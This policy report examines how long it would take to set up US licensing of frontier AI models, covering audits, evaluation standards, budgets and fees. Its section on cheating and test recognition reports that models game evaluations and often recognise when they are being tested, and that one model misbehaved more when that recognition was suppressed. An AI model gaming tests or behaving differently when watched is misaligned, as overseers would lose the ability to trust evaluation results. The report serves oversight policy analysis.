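Several private arrangements for overseeing AI will start well before any federal licensing does. At the end of September 2026, the leaders of major AI companies signed a White House accord on self-regulation, which President Trump called morally binding. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the companies have committed to setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee will oversee the internal teams and assess compliance with the accord. It is supposed to meet by January 31, 2027.

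A company can sign a contract with an auditor in three months, but an NRC recruit usually needs longer than that to earn basic certification. The companies must therefore hire people who already know the work, and the auditors will compete for the same small group that a government inspectorate would need. The companies may also choose their auditors before the committee first meets, in which case nobody independent will have decided what a proper audit includes. An auditor hired by December might not produce a useful finding until well into 2027.

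State law will add to the demand. Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, which gives audit firms at least a year to build teams. California's auditor registry should make those firms easier to find, but registration doesn't show that a firm can detect a falsified training log. The verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act would need a license, which is a stricter check.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, offers an example of more demanding private auditing. It has placed evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Someone in that position can see models before their release, learn how the company stores its records and ask an engineer about something odd the day they notice it. A visiting inspector might need most of a three-week visit to learn as much.

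A second reader of the AI Futures Project's plan objected that Anthropic can withdraw this access whenever it likes. A company can welcome evaluators while their findings cause little disruption, then restrict them once a finding would delay a training run. Evaluators who know this may also soften their criticism to keep their access, and the public would have trouble telling if they had.

One reply in the same discussion accepted the objection and pointed to banking, where the law gives examiners access, so they can arrive unannounced and a bank can't realistically refuse them. The commenter also noted that companies taking part in a METR risk report could redact findings and leave, but argued that the technical side of deep access already works and only the legal basis is missing.

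Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual insurer that the AI companies would own and that would enforce safety standards. If the law required insurance, a developer that shut out its auditors could lose its cover and have to stop operating. That would give the auditors leverage without a government inspectorate. But the insurer would have so few owners that each would know a strict rule might soon apply to its own models.

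Another argument for voluntary access is that expelling an evaluator would embarrass a company in front of its customers, investors and staff. The risk of embarrassment probably deters abrupt expulsion, but it is less effective against gradual restriction, such as leaving a new internal model off the list that evaluators can see.

The banking reply is the most convincing. A licensing statute could make auditor access a condition of the license, so Northmoor would lose its permission to train models if it shut the auditors out. Congress can write that clause in a day, but training the people who will use that access takes a year or more. Voluntary audits are useful in the meantime because they give those people practice at real companies. An evaluator who has spent 2027 inside a developer and is willing to stop working for the industry would be an excellent candidate for the agency's first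 group of inspectors.

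## Evaluation procedures and technical standards

An inspector can confirm that Northmoor ran the tests it reported on the model it plans to release. The agency still has to decide whether the results are good enough for a license, which requires tests, a method for running them, and a passing threshold. The threshold is the hardest of these to set, and the tests go out of date faster than committees usually write standards.

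### From a benchmark to a pass mark

Suppose the agency wants to know whether Northmoor's model could break into a hospital's network. People use the word "standard" loosely for several things that could help:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score them. Northmoor's model might complete 31 of 50 simulated break-ins. The agency can compare that with other models' scores, but the number doesn't show whether 31 is dangerous.
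- An evaluation procedure adds written instructions, such as which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, what counts as cheating and what result passes. Two teams that follow the procedure should get roughly the same answer.
- A technical standard is a document that a recognized committee has agreed on. It may contain an evaluation procedure, but many standards only describe how a company should organize its work.
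- A pass mark that can justify refusing a license is a result that the agency can defend in court as the boundary of acceptable risk.

An official could set a threshold in an afternoon, and China has set one for its chatbot test. To defend its threshold, an American agency would need evidence that models above it are much more dangerous than models below it. Car safety officials can check their crash tests against records of real crashes, but frontier AI has produced only a few serious incidents, and an agency that waited for enough of them to calibrate a test would act too late.

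Chance makes the problem worse. If Northmoor's model fails all 20 of its attempts at a break-in, the agency still can't rule out a 14% success rate, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row in about 1 case in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the agency would need about 300 failures in a row. If each attempt takes two days and the agency has 20 copies of the simulated network, testing one kind of attack would take 30 days.

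A low score can also mean that the testers did a poor job. A model may fail with basic tools and succeed with better ones or more time, and a company that wants a license has little reason to look for the better tools.

Congress could make it easier to refuse a license by putting the burden of proof on the applicant, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it asked for "reasonable assurance". The agency could then refuse because Northmoor's evidence was too weak, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. A court would still want to know what evidence would have been enough, so this reduces the need for a pass mark but doesn't remove it.

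So far, European standards writers have let companies decide which risks are acceptable. The European Commission asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). But the draft standard on risk management requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. This is sensible for a law that covers products as different as hiring software and medical devices. A licensing agency could not rely on it, however, because Northmoor would be setting the criteria for its own licence.

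### Four development times

| Document | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Risk Management Framework | Congress orders it, January 2021 | Published January 2023 | 25 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Drafting opens, September 2024 | Published July 2025 | 9 |
| European standard on quality management (EN 18286) | Commission's request, May 2023 | Adopted July 2026, legal effect October 2026 | 38 to adoption, 41 to legal effect |
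| European standard on AI cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Commission's request, May 2023 | Publication planned for January 2027 | 44 |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the American framework. NIST asked for public comments in July 2021 and issued two full drafts in 2022. The framework gives organizations a common process for managing AI risks. It took two years, even though it is voluntary and contains no test that a model must pass.

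The EU code was written much faster. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, who did not have to agree on every sentence. It was due on May 2, 2025, and came out on July 10, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to decide in advance which risks they would accept, so here too each developer proposes its own limit.

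The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission has requested and then accepted. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The code gives no such presumption, and the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

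Adopting an existing standard may save little time if it does not meet all of a law's requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which usually plans its projects on schedules of 18 to 36 months, published ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management in December 2023. But this standard does not cover all the AI Act's requirements for quality management, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce. Europe therefore wrote EN 18286 as well.

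The code is probably the best precedent for a licensing agency. An agency that writes its own evaluation procedure, with outside experts and without a committee vote, could reasonably expect to finish the text in about a year. The code's drafters took nine months, but they never had to agree on a common pass mark, so their schedule is little help in estimating how long that would take.

### Where European committees spent the time

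The Commission asked two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI Act standards. Their members are Europe's national standards bodies. The history of EN 18286, the only one of the requested standards to be finished by October 2026, shows where 41 months went:

1. Experts wrote a working draft and argued over it. The draft was ready for the public in October 2025, about 29 months after the request.
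2. National standards bodies held a public enquiry, which closed on January 22, 2026. This took about 3 months.
3. The committee dealt with the comments and put the text to a formal vote, which closed on June 11, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. This took almost 5 months.
4. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12, a month later.
5. The Commission reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal on October 14, another 3 months. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives both dates. The presumption of compliance applies only after this last step.

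Drafting took about 70% of the time, as it did for many of the American rules that GAO studied. ETUC reported that the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, but many of the experts were new to drafting standards, according to slides from the committee's secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). They also had to reach consensus on documents that were the first of their kind. On risk management alone, the drafters had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text.

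In a late check in 2025, the Commission found that the working draft of the cybersecurity standard did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The draft went to public enquiry on May 7, 2026, more than eight months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

Tighter deadlines did not help much. CEN and CENELEC told Euronews in April 2025 that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025). Two months later, the Commission replaced the missed April deadline with August 31, 2025, which was 69 days away, and the two bodies missed that deadline too.

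In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The new process was meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, but the planned date for cybersecurity is already later. The process also lost some goodwill, and leaders of several of the standards asked for the consensus process back (MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*). In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

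The finished standard would be of limited use in deciding whether to grant a license. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for companies' governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An inspector could use it to check whether Northmoor runs its safety work properly, but not whether its model is too dangerous to release. The international standards on testing AI were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

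### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start depend on whether standards and other support were ready. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU chose fixed dates instead. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second.

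The delay is 16 months for one group and 12 for the other. The amending law cites late standards and guidance and the late creation of national authorities as reasons, so better committees alone might not have kept the original dates. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by it.

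The duties for general-purpose models, which are much closer to frontier licensing, took effect on schedule in August 2025. The Commission had the code ready and did not wait for a standard.

If a licensing law can't take effect until a technical standard is finished, the committee writing the standard controls when licensing starts. Some committee members work for companies that would need a license. They can cause a delay without acting in bad faith, because a consensus process takes as long to resolve an honest objection as a tactical one. The statute should therefore set a date by which the agency must publish its own interim procedure if the committee has not finished. The AI Act has a similar fallback, which lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, but the amending law lists these specifications among the items that were late.

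### How long a test stays useful

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that it had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models.

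The 14-month figure comes from one test, in a subject where answers are fairly easy to check, so it is only a rough guide to how long a test of cyberattacks or biology would last. But Epoch designed the test to be unusually hard, and it still lasted less than half as long as EN 18286 took to write.

METR's "time horizon" measure has a similar problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested was already at that level. METR could not have used those tasks to check a license condition based on a 40-hour limit.

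A test of dangerous capabilities can lose much of its value well before models saturate it. A low score helps show that a model is safe to release, but once models do well, the agency has to judge Northmoor's safeguards instead, such as whether its filters can stop a customer from using the model to attack a hospital. That requires a different test, in which people try to get around the filters, and the agency would need to have it ready before then.

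### Cheating, test recognition and the steps of an agent

Cheating by the most capable models also makes their scores harder to interpret. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose one way of counting gave 10 hours and another gave 200 (invented numbers). With a 40-hour limit, Northmoor would get a license under the first method but not the second, although the model had done the same things. The evaluation procedure has to specify how to count cheating before anyone sees the results.

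Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models had to distinguish tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and its successors are probably better at this.

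In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of their tests. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but given this result, an agency should treat good behavior in a test as weaker evidence than the same behavior in ordinary use. Inspectors with access to Northmoor's internal logs could compare the two, which an outside tester with only a test account can't do.

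Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need a different kind of scoring. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the customer's passport details to the wrong company.

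If 300 test runs have 500 steps each and a person needs 10 seconds to check each step, checking them all takes about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person. The agency would probably have another AI model read the transcripts and flag suspicious steps for a person to check. It would then have to test that model too, for instance by planting known violations in the transcripts and counting how many the model missed.

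### What to fix in the standard and what to leave to guidance

If a standard takes 24 to 36 months to produce and its tests stay useful for 14 months, a committee that chooses the tests at the start will publish them 10 to 22 months too late. Tests chosen later can still become outdated soon after publication. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from its public draft to the Official Journal, even with an accelerated process, so tests chosen for that draft would have had about two months left.

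Tests in a binding American rule would have much the same problem. An agency can make a private standard binding by referring to it in a regulation, but the reference covers only the edition it names. To adopt a new edition, the agency generally has to amend the regulation, which usually requires another round of notice and comment.

The binding text should therefore contain what stays true when models change and leave the rest to documents the agency can revise quickly. The lifetimes in this table are rough judgments, except for the 14-month figure.

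| Matter | Where it belongs | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| The harms that justify refusing a license | Statute | Until Congress changes its mind |
| Testers' access to the model, records of every step, treatment of cheating, reporting of uncertainty | Rule or technical standard | 3 to 5 years |
| Tools, computing budget and number of attempts | Guidance | About a year |
| The test tasks themselves | Confidential test bank | About 14 months, less after a leak |
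| The score that triggers refusal or a closer review | Guidance, with reasons in each decision | As long as the tests it refers to |

Guidance doesn't bind anyone in the way a rule does, so with the score in guidance, the agency could not refuse Northmoor a license on its score alone. It would have to explain why that score showed an unacceptable risk in this case and consider any evidence Northmoor offered in reply. That makes each refusal slower and easier to challenge. A fixed number in a rule would be easier to apply, but it would probably be wrong within a year or two.

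The tasks have to stay secret because developers could otherwise train on them, even by accident. In Europe, this is a strong reason to keep them out of harmonised standards. The Commission's 2025 decision notes that the EU's highest court has recognized an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, so anyone might be able to request the tasks. Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking the tasks for mistakes, though the agency could publish each task when retiring it.

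Keeping the test bank current would be permanent work. Suppose the agency wants three usable tests in each of three areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over agents. If each of the nine lasts 14 months, the agency needs 9 ÷ 14 × 12, or almost eight, new tests a year. If a team takes six months to build one (an invented figure), the agency needs four teams building tests full-time.

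CAISSI, the Commerce Department's renamed AI testing center, would be the natural place for this work in the United States. But the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research. A laboratory method normally becomes a standard after other testers copy it and point out its mistakes, which they can't do if it isn't published.

### Would a frozen frontier let test writers catch up?

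In principle, a pause would keep models from becoming too capable for their tests, so tests that a committee chose at the start of a 24-month process could still be useful at the end. But under a ban on training larger models, developers could still make existing models more capable by giving them better tools or more computing time for each question.

The best reason to expect a benefit from a pause is that test writers are already behind. METR's tasks were too short for models that existed in May 2026, so it would still have had work to do if training had stopped that month. Some of that work takes time regardless of how fast models improve, because test writers have to pay people to do a task to learn how hard it is for them. Having three experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 200 hours would require 30,000 hours of work, or about six months for a team of 30. Without a pause, developers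 might well release a model that can do most of the tasks during those six months.

However, test writers learn what to look for from new models. Nobody knows to write a rule against a new way of cheating until a model uses it. Test writers also can't easily tell whether a task that every model fails is very hard or broken without a more capable model, although human experts can settle that for tasks short enough to attempt. Tests written during a long freeze would be partly guesswork for the next models, although they would be thorough for the frozen ones. The next models might also be a larger step than usual, because researchers could keep improving their methods on paper during the training ban.

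The backlog makes the first argument stronger for roughly the first year of a freeze. That is a guess, but the work on human comparisons, rules on cheating and the scoring of agents' steps could easily fill a year without any new models. After that, the shortage of new models would matter more, and extra months would improve the tests less and less.

Licensing conditions could reduce the problem when training resumed. If Northmoor planned a model with ten times the compute of its last one, the agency could require it to stop each time the compute doubled and hand over a copy for testing. It would stop three times, at two, four and eight times the compute of the last model. If the testers needed a month at each stop, the run would take three months longer, but they would see new behavior when the model had used only about twice as much compute as the last one they had studied.

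## Appropriations and fees as limits on speed

A licensing agency has to pay test writers, inspectors and the lawyers who draft its rules long before it has any licensees to charge. In the United States, that money normally comes from annual spending bills, which Congress nearly always passes late. An agency that Congress creates in March can easily wait until the following winter for its first budget.

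### Authorizing and appropriating

An authorizing law sets up a program and may state how much Congress expects to spend on it, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress appropriates the money, usually in a separate law. Appropriators can provide less than the authorized amount, or nothing.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Commerce Department's AI testing center for fiscal 2026. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, which would authorize $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the center needed.

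Even the $10 million was a ceiling. The statement accompanying the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI work at NIST, the center's parent institute, but "up to" $10 million for the center.

The center, now called CAISSI, gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. That implies about $80 million a year for the British institute. CAISSI also had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. One director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since August, Congress had been asking why the center no longer published its test results. A larger budget would help only if a director stayed long enough to use it to hire staff.

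### The budget year

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and takes the number of the calendar year in which it ends. Preparing for it takes about 18 months. For fiscal 2028, the usual schedule is:

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2026 | Agencies draft their requests |
| September 2026 | Agencies send them to the White House budget office |
| Late November 2026 | The budget office tells each agency what the President will request |
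| February 2027 | The President sends the budget to Congress, often late |
| March and April 2027 | Committees hold hearings, and Congress is supposed to agree on total spending |
| May to July 2027 | The appropriations committees write and approve their bills |
| By September 30, 2027 | Both chambers pass the bills and the President signs them |
| October 1, 2027 | Fiscal 2028 begins |

Congress funds most agencies through 12 regular bills, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* explains. It last finished all of them on time for fiscal 1997. When it misses the deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that normally extends the previous year's funding. The Commerce Department, where both the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363 would put their new offices, has had to wait every year recently:

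| Fiscal year | Full-year Commerce funding became law | Days after October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | March 15, 2022 | 165 |
| 2023 | December 29, 2022 | 89 |
| 2024 | March 9, 2024 | 160 |
| 2025 | March 15, 2025 (a stopgap for the whole year) | 165 |
| 2026 | January 23, 2026 | 114 |

The average delay was 139 days, or about four and a half months.

If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a stopgap, the affected agencies shut down. The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, lasted 43 days, and the Department of Homeland Security had a separate 76-day shutdown in 2026, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. During a shutdown, a licensing agency would have to send most of its staff home. A public comment period could continue, but no one at the agency would be reading the comments.

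Appropriations for fiscal 2027 are late too. At the end of November 2026, the House had passed 3 of the 12 bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The government was running on a stopgap due to expire on December 11. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2027, wanted another stopgap into January so that the new Democratic majority could have more say over spending. A December shutdown was becoming more likely, mainly because of disputes over defense spending and the war in Iran, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

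The current stopgap passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). Stopgaps can pass easily because they mostly leave existing funding alone, which also makes them bad for new agencies. Section 104 of the current one bars spending on programs that lacked funding and authority in fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section*.

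Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap spending bill. The White House's list of anomalies for the next stopgap includes $5 billion for missile defense and more than $21 billion for submarines, IBTimes UK reported. An AI agency would need far less money, but its supporters would have to get it onto that list.

### An agency created in March

Suppose Congress enacts the licensing law on March 2, 2027, the date in the hypothetical rulemaking schedule. The President's budget for fiscal 2028 has already gone to Congress without any money for the agency. Appropriators can still add some over the summer, but it won't arrive before October 1. The license rule, the agency's most important, is due within 180 days, on August 29, which is 33 days before the agency's first ordinary budget begins.

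| How the agency gets its first money | Date | Months after the law |
|---|---|---|
| The licensing law appropriates it | March 2027 | 0 |
| A regular spending bill passes on time | October 1, 2027 | 7 |
| The bill is late by the recent average | Mid-February 2028 | 11½ |
| A stopgap lasts all year and bars new programs | October 1, 2028 | 19 |

The 11½-month wait is the most realistic if the licensing law provides no money. The agency could do some work during that time if Congress put it inside an existing department, which could lend it staff and move limited sums between accounts after notifying the appropriations committees. A new independent agency would have no parent department to provide staff or money.

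An appropriation also doesn't guarantee that the agency can spend the money. In a "pocket rescission," the President asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress decides. Akin expects the incoming Democratic leaders to demand limits on the practice. Congress can protect a particular agency by giving it money with no expiry date.

### When an agency can spend its fees

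An agency can charge the industry fees to fund its work, but it can't always keep what it collects. Under federal law, officials must deposit money they receive in the Treasury, and the agency can spend it only if Congress has given permission. The draft fiscal 2027 Commerce bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), for example, would let a trade agency keep $12 million in fees "notwithstanding" that law. Without such a clause, a fee reduces the government's deficit but doesn't pay the regulator's staff.

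The Great American AI Act, the U.S. House discussion draft from June, authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. The money was to "remain available until expended," which would have protected it from a pocket rescission once Congress had appropriated it. The draft also let the center charge large developers and the private verification organizations for its costs, and spend the fees "without further appropriation."

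But the center could set those fees only through notice and comment, and the section expired three years after enactment. A fee rule on the ordinary schedule would have taken effect after about two years, leaving one year to collect fees. Until the rule took effect, the center would have depended on the annual appropriation.

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act; Obernolte, 2026) authorizes no appropriation and requires fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers. Writing rules, licensing verification organizations and reviewing incident reports would all need money from elsewhere. The fee clause doesn't let the Under Secretary spend the fees, so even the registry would probably need an appropriation.

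### Drug makers and nuclear plants

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of October 1992 is the usual example of fees that made a regulator faster. Drug companies complained of long reviews, and the FDA said it needed more reviewers. Under the act, companies paid fees for applications, products and factories. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in the first year, and planned fee revenue rose from $36 million in fiscal 1993 to $84 million in 1997. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six.

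GAO reported in 2002 that the fees had let the FDA increase its number of reviewers by 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees were probably a major cause, because a shortage of reviewers had been holding up applications. But the deadlines and better management began at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the fees.

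The FDA also had to wait to use the first year's fees. The act let it collect and spend them only to the extent that an appropriations law allowed, and Congress gave that permission about eight months later, in a supplemental spending law. The delay did little harm because the FDA already had a budget and more than a thousand people working on drug reviews, which a new AI agency would lack.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers much more of its budget from industry. In 1990 Congress required it to collect roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, though later laws have excluded some costs. The NRC bills companies by the hour for work such as reviewing their applications, at a normal rate of just over $300. Each operating reactor also pays an annual fee of about $5 million toward general costs.

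Congress appropriates the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget each year, and the fees the agency collects from the industry reimburse the Treasury. The fees reduce the cost to taxpayers, but the agency still depends on spending bills that may pass late. Since 2019 the law has also excluded the cost of preparing rules for advanced reactors from the fees, so existing plants don't have to pay for the regulation of future competitors. An AI agency would have the same problem of who should pay for preparatory work, which would be almost all of its work in its first years.

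### The audit regulator

Congress avoided most of these delays when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies. It is legally a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget.

| Date | Event | Months since the law |
|---|---|---|
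| July 30, 2002 | President Bush signs the act | 0 |
| October 25, 2002 | SEC appoints the first board members | 3 |
| January 2003 | Board begins work | 5 |
| April 25, 2003 | SEC finds the board ready to operate | 9 |
| During 2003 | Board carries out limited inspections of the four largest audit firms | No more than 17 |
| October 22, 2003 | American audit firms must have registered | 15 |
| August 2004 | Board publishes its first inspection reports | 25 |

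The board gets most of its money from a levy on public companies, divided according to their stock-market value. The act establishes the levy, so the board doesn't need an annual appropriation. Because the board could not bill companies until it had staff and an approved budget, the act also let the Treasury advance enough money for the first year.

That advance mattered because fiscal 2003 began under stopgap funding. The remaining full-year spending bills became law on February 20, 2003, after the board had started work. The SEC declared the board ready one day before the 270-day deadline, even though its first chairman had resigned in November, before the board's first meeting.

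Other factors besides funding helped the board move quickly. Audit firms had followed written standards for decades, and in April 2003 the board adopted those standards on an interim basis. It could hire experienced auditors at salaries well above the civil service scale, and the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen had left many of them looking for work. The four largest firms also accepted the 2003 inspections voluntarily.

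An AI regulator with the same funding as the PCAOB could start hiring about as quickly, but it would have no comparable standards to adopt and far fewer inspectors to recruit. The PCAOB's nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time needed to open a well-funded office, but building a licensing regime would take much longer.

### A $200 million levy on a few developers

The PCAOB divides its costs among thousands of companies, while an AI regulator would have only a few to charge. Suppose it needs $200 million a year. That is an invented budget, equal to 20 times CAISSI's and twice what the June draft authorized. If every developer paid the same amount:

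- 5 developers would pay $40 million each.
- 10 developers would pay $20 million each.
- 15 developers, the most that Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover, would pay about $13 million each.

An equal levy would be hard on Northmoor, which spends about $667 million a year on AI development and earns about $100 million. With five payers, its $40 million share would equal 6% of its development spending and 40% of its revenue.

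The regulator could instead divide the cost by development spending. If Northmoor's four competitors each spend $10 billion a year (also invented), the five developers spend about $40.7 billion together, and a levy of 0.49% raises $200 million. Northmoor would pay about $3.3 million and each competitor about $49 million.

A levy of 0.5% is unlikely to slow any developer much. Even if all five spent only the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a "very large" developer, which works out to $3.3 billion a year, the rate would rise to 1.2%.

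With so few companies paying fees, the regulator's funding would depend heavily on each one. If one of the four large competitors left the market, the others would have to pay about a third more, or the regulator would have to cut its budget. A reserve of six months' spending would give the regulator time to adjust.

The agency would still need an advance for its first year. If the Treasury lent it $60 million and the developers repaid the loan over three years without interest, the annual levy would rise from $200 million to $220 million during those three years. That is a small price for starting work in month 0 instead of month 11 or 12.

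### Who pays and who decides

The usual objection to fees is that a regulator comes to serve the companies that pay for it. The FDA's experience gives this objection some support. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, which asks for faster reviews. GAO found that a larger share of drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons after the 1992 act than before, although the size of the difference depended on which years it compared.

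Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. The finding is also about deadlines, which Congress could impose on an agency that charges no fees. But the FDA accepted its deadlines to get the fee money, so deadlines and fees are hard to separate in practice.

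Supporters of fees can reply that annual appropriations leave a regulator open to pressure too. A developer that dislikes a decision can lobby the appropriations committees to cut the agency's budget, and a cut in a large spending bill attracts little attention. With a compulsory levy, Northmoor would pay the same amount whether or not it received a license, so the agency would lose no revenue by refusing one.

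This reply is convincing for a levy like the PCAOB's but much weaker for fees like the FDA's. The statute should fix the formula permanently, keep developers out of negotiations over the amount, and avoid tying the money to how quickly the agency approves applications. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of public companies, but the companies pay most of its costs. Congress could partly copy this separation by also charging cloud companies and chip makers, but several of them own shares in AI developers.

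Members of Congress may object that a permanent levy weakens their control. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Constitution allows Congress to fund an agency without annual appropriations, in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. Congress can still change such an arrangement, as it did in 2025 when it cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half.

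Even a well-designed levy won't stop companies from influencing a regulator by offering its staff jobs. In 2018 federal prosecutors charged former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and partners at the audit firm KPMG over a scheme to leak the board's confidential inspection plans. KPMG had hired some of those employees from the board, and it learned from the leaks which of its audits the inspectors would examine. An AI developer that learned which training run inspectors planned to check could alter its logs before they arrived.

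## How the components fit into one schedule

A levy could give a licensing agency money from its first day, but Northmoor would still have to wait for a rule, inspectors and tests. How long it waits depends on which of these the agency can work on at the same time.

### Which steps have to wait

Congress has to pass the law before the agency can spend money or appoint anyone. The agency then needs staff before it can write the rule, train inspectors or design tests, but it can do those three jobs side by side. It can't decide Northmoor's application until it has finished all three. In a formula:

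time to first full license = statute + money and appointments + the longest of (rule and court review; hiring and qualification; evaluation procedure) + review of the first application

The longest of the three jobs in parentheses is on the critical path, so finishing the other two sooner does not get the license issued any earlier.

The formula assumes that inspectors can train on a draft rule. If the agency waited for the final rule to train anyone, the time for rulemaking and the time for training would have to be added together. The formula also assumes that no work starts before the money arrives, which is slightly pessimistic, because an existing department could lend a few people to begin drafting.

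### Low, middle and high values

The values below are in months and come from cases and estimates in the earlier sections. The choice of values and the totals are original to this report.

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2 (aviation security act, 2001) | 22 (Dodd-Frank) | 38 (no law until the Congress elected in 2028) |
| Money and appointments | 5 (PCAOB begins work) | 12 (spending bill late by the recent average) | 19 (stopgap that lasts all year) |
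| Rule and court review | 6 (DHS interim final rule on chemical plants) | 24 (FAA space rule, no court challenge) | 36 (the FAA's time plus a 12-month stay) |
| Hiring and qualification | 9 (first tests by the UK AI institute) | 18 (12 inspectors, qualifying at 8 a year) | 36 (FDA inspectors for foreign drug plants) |
| Evaluation procedure | 9 (EU code of practice) | 25 (NIST's AI framework) | 41 (European standard EN 18286) |
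| Review of the first application | 6 (DHS security plan accepted the first time) | 10 (median standard FDA drug review, 2018) | 20 (DHS security plan sent back for revision) |

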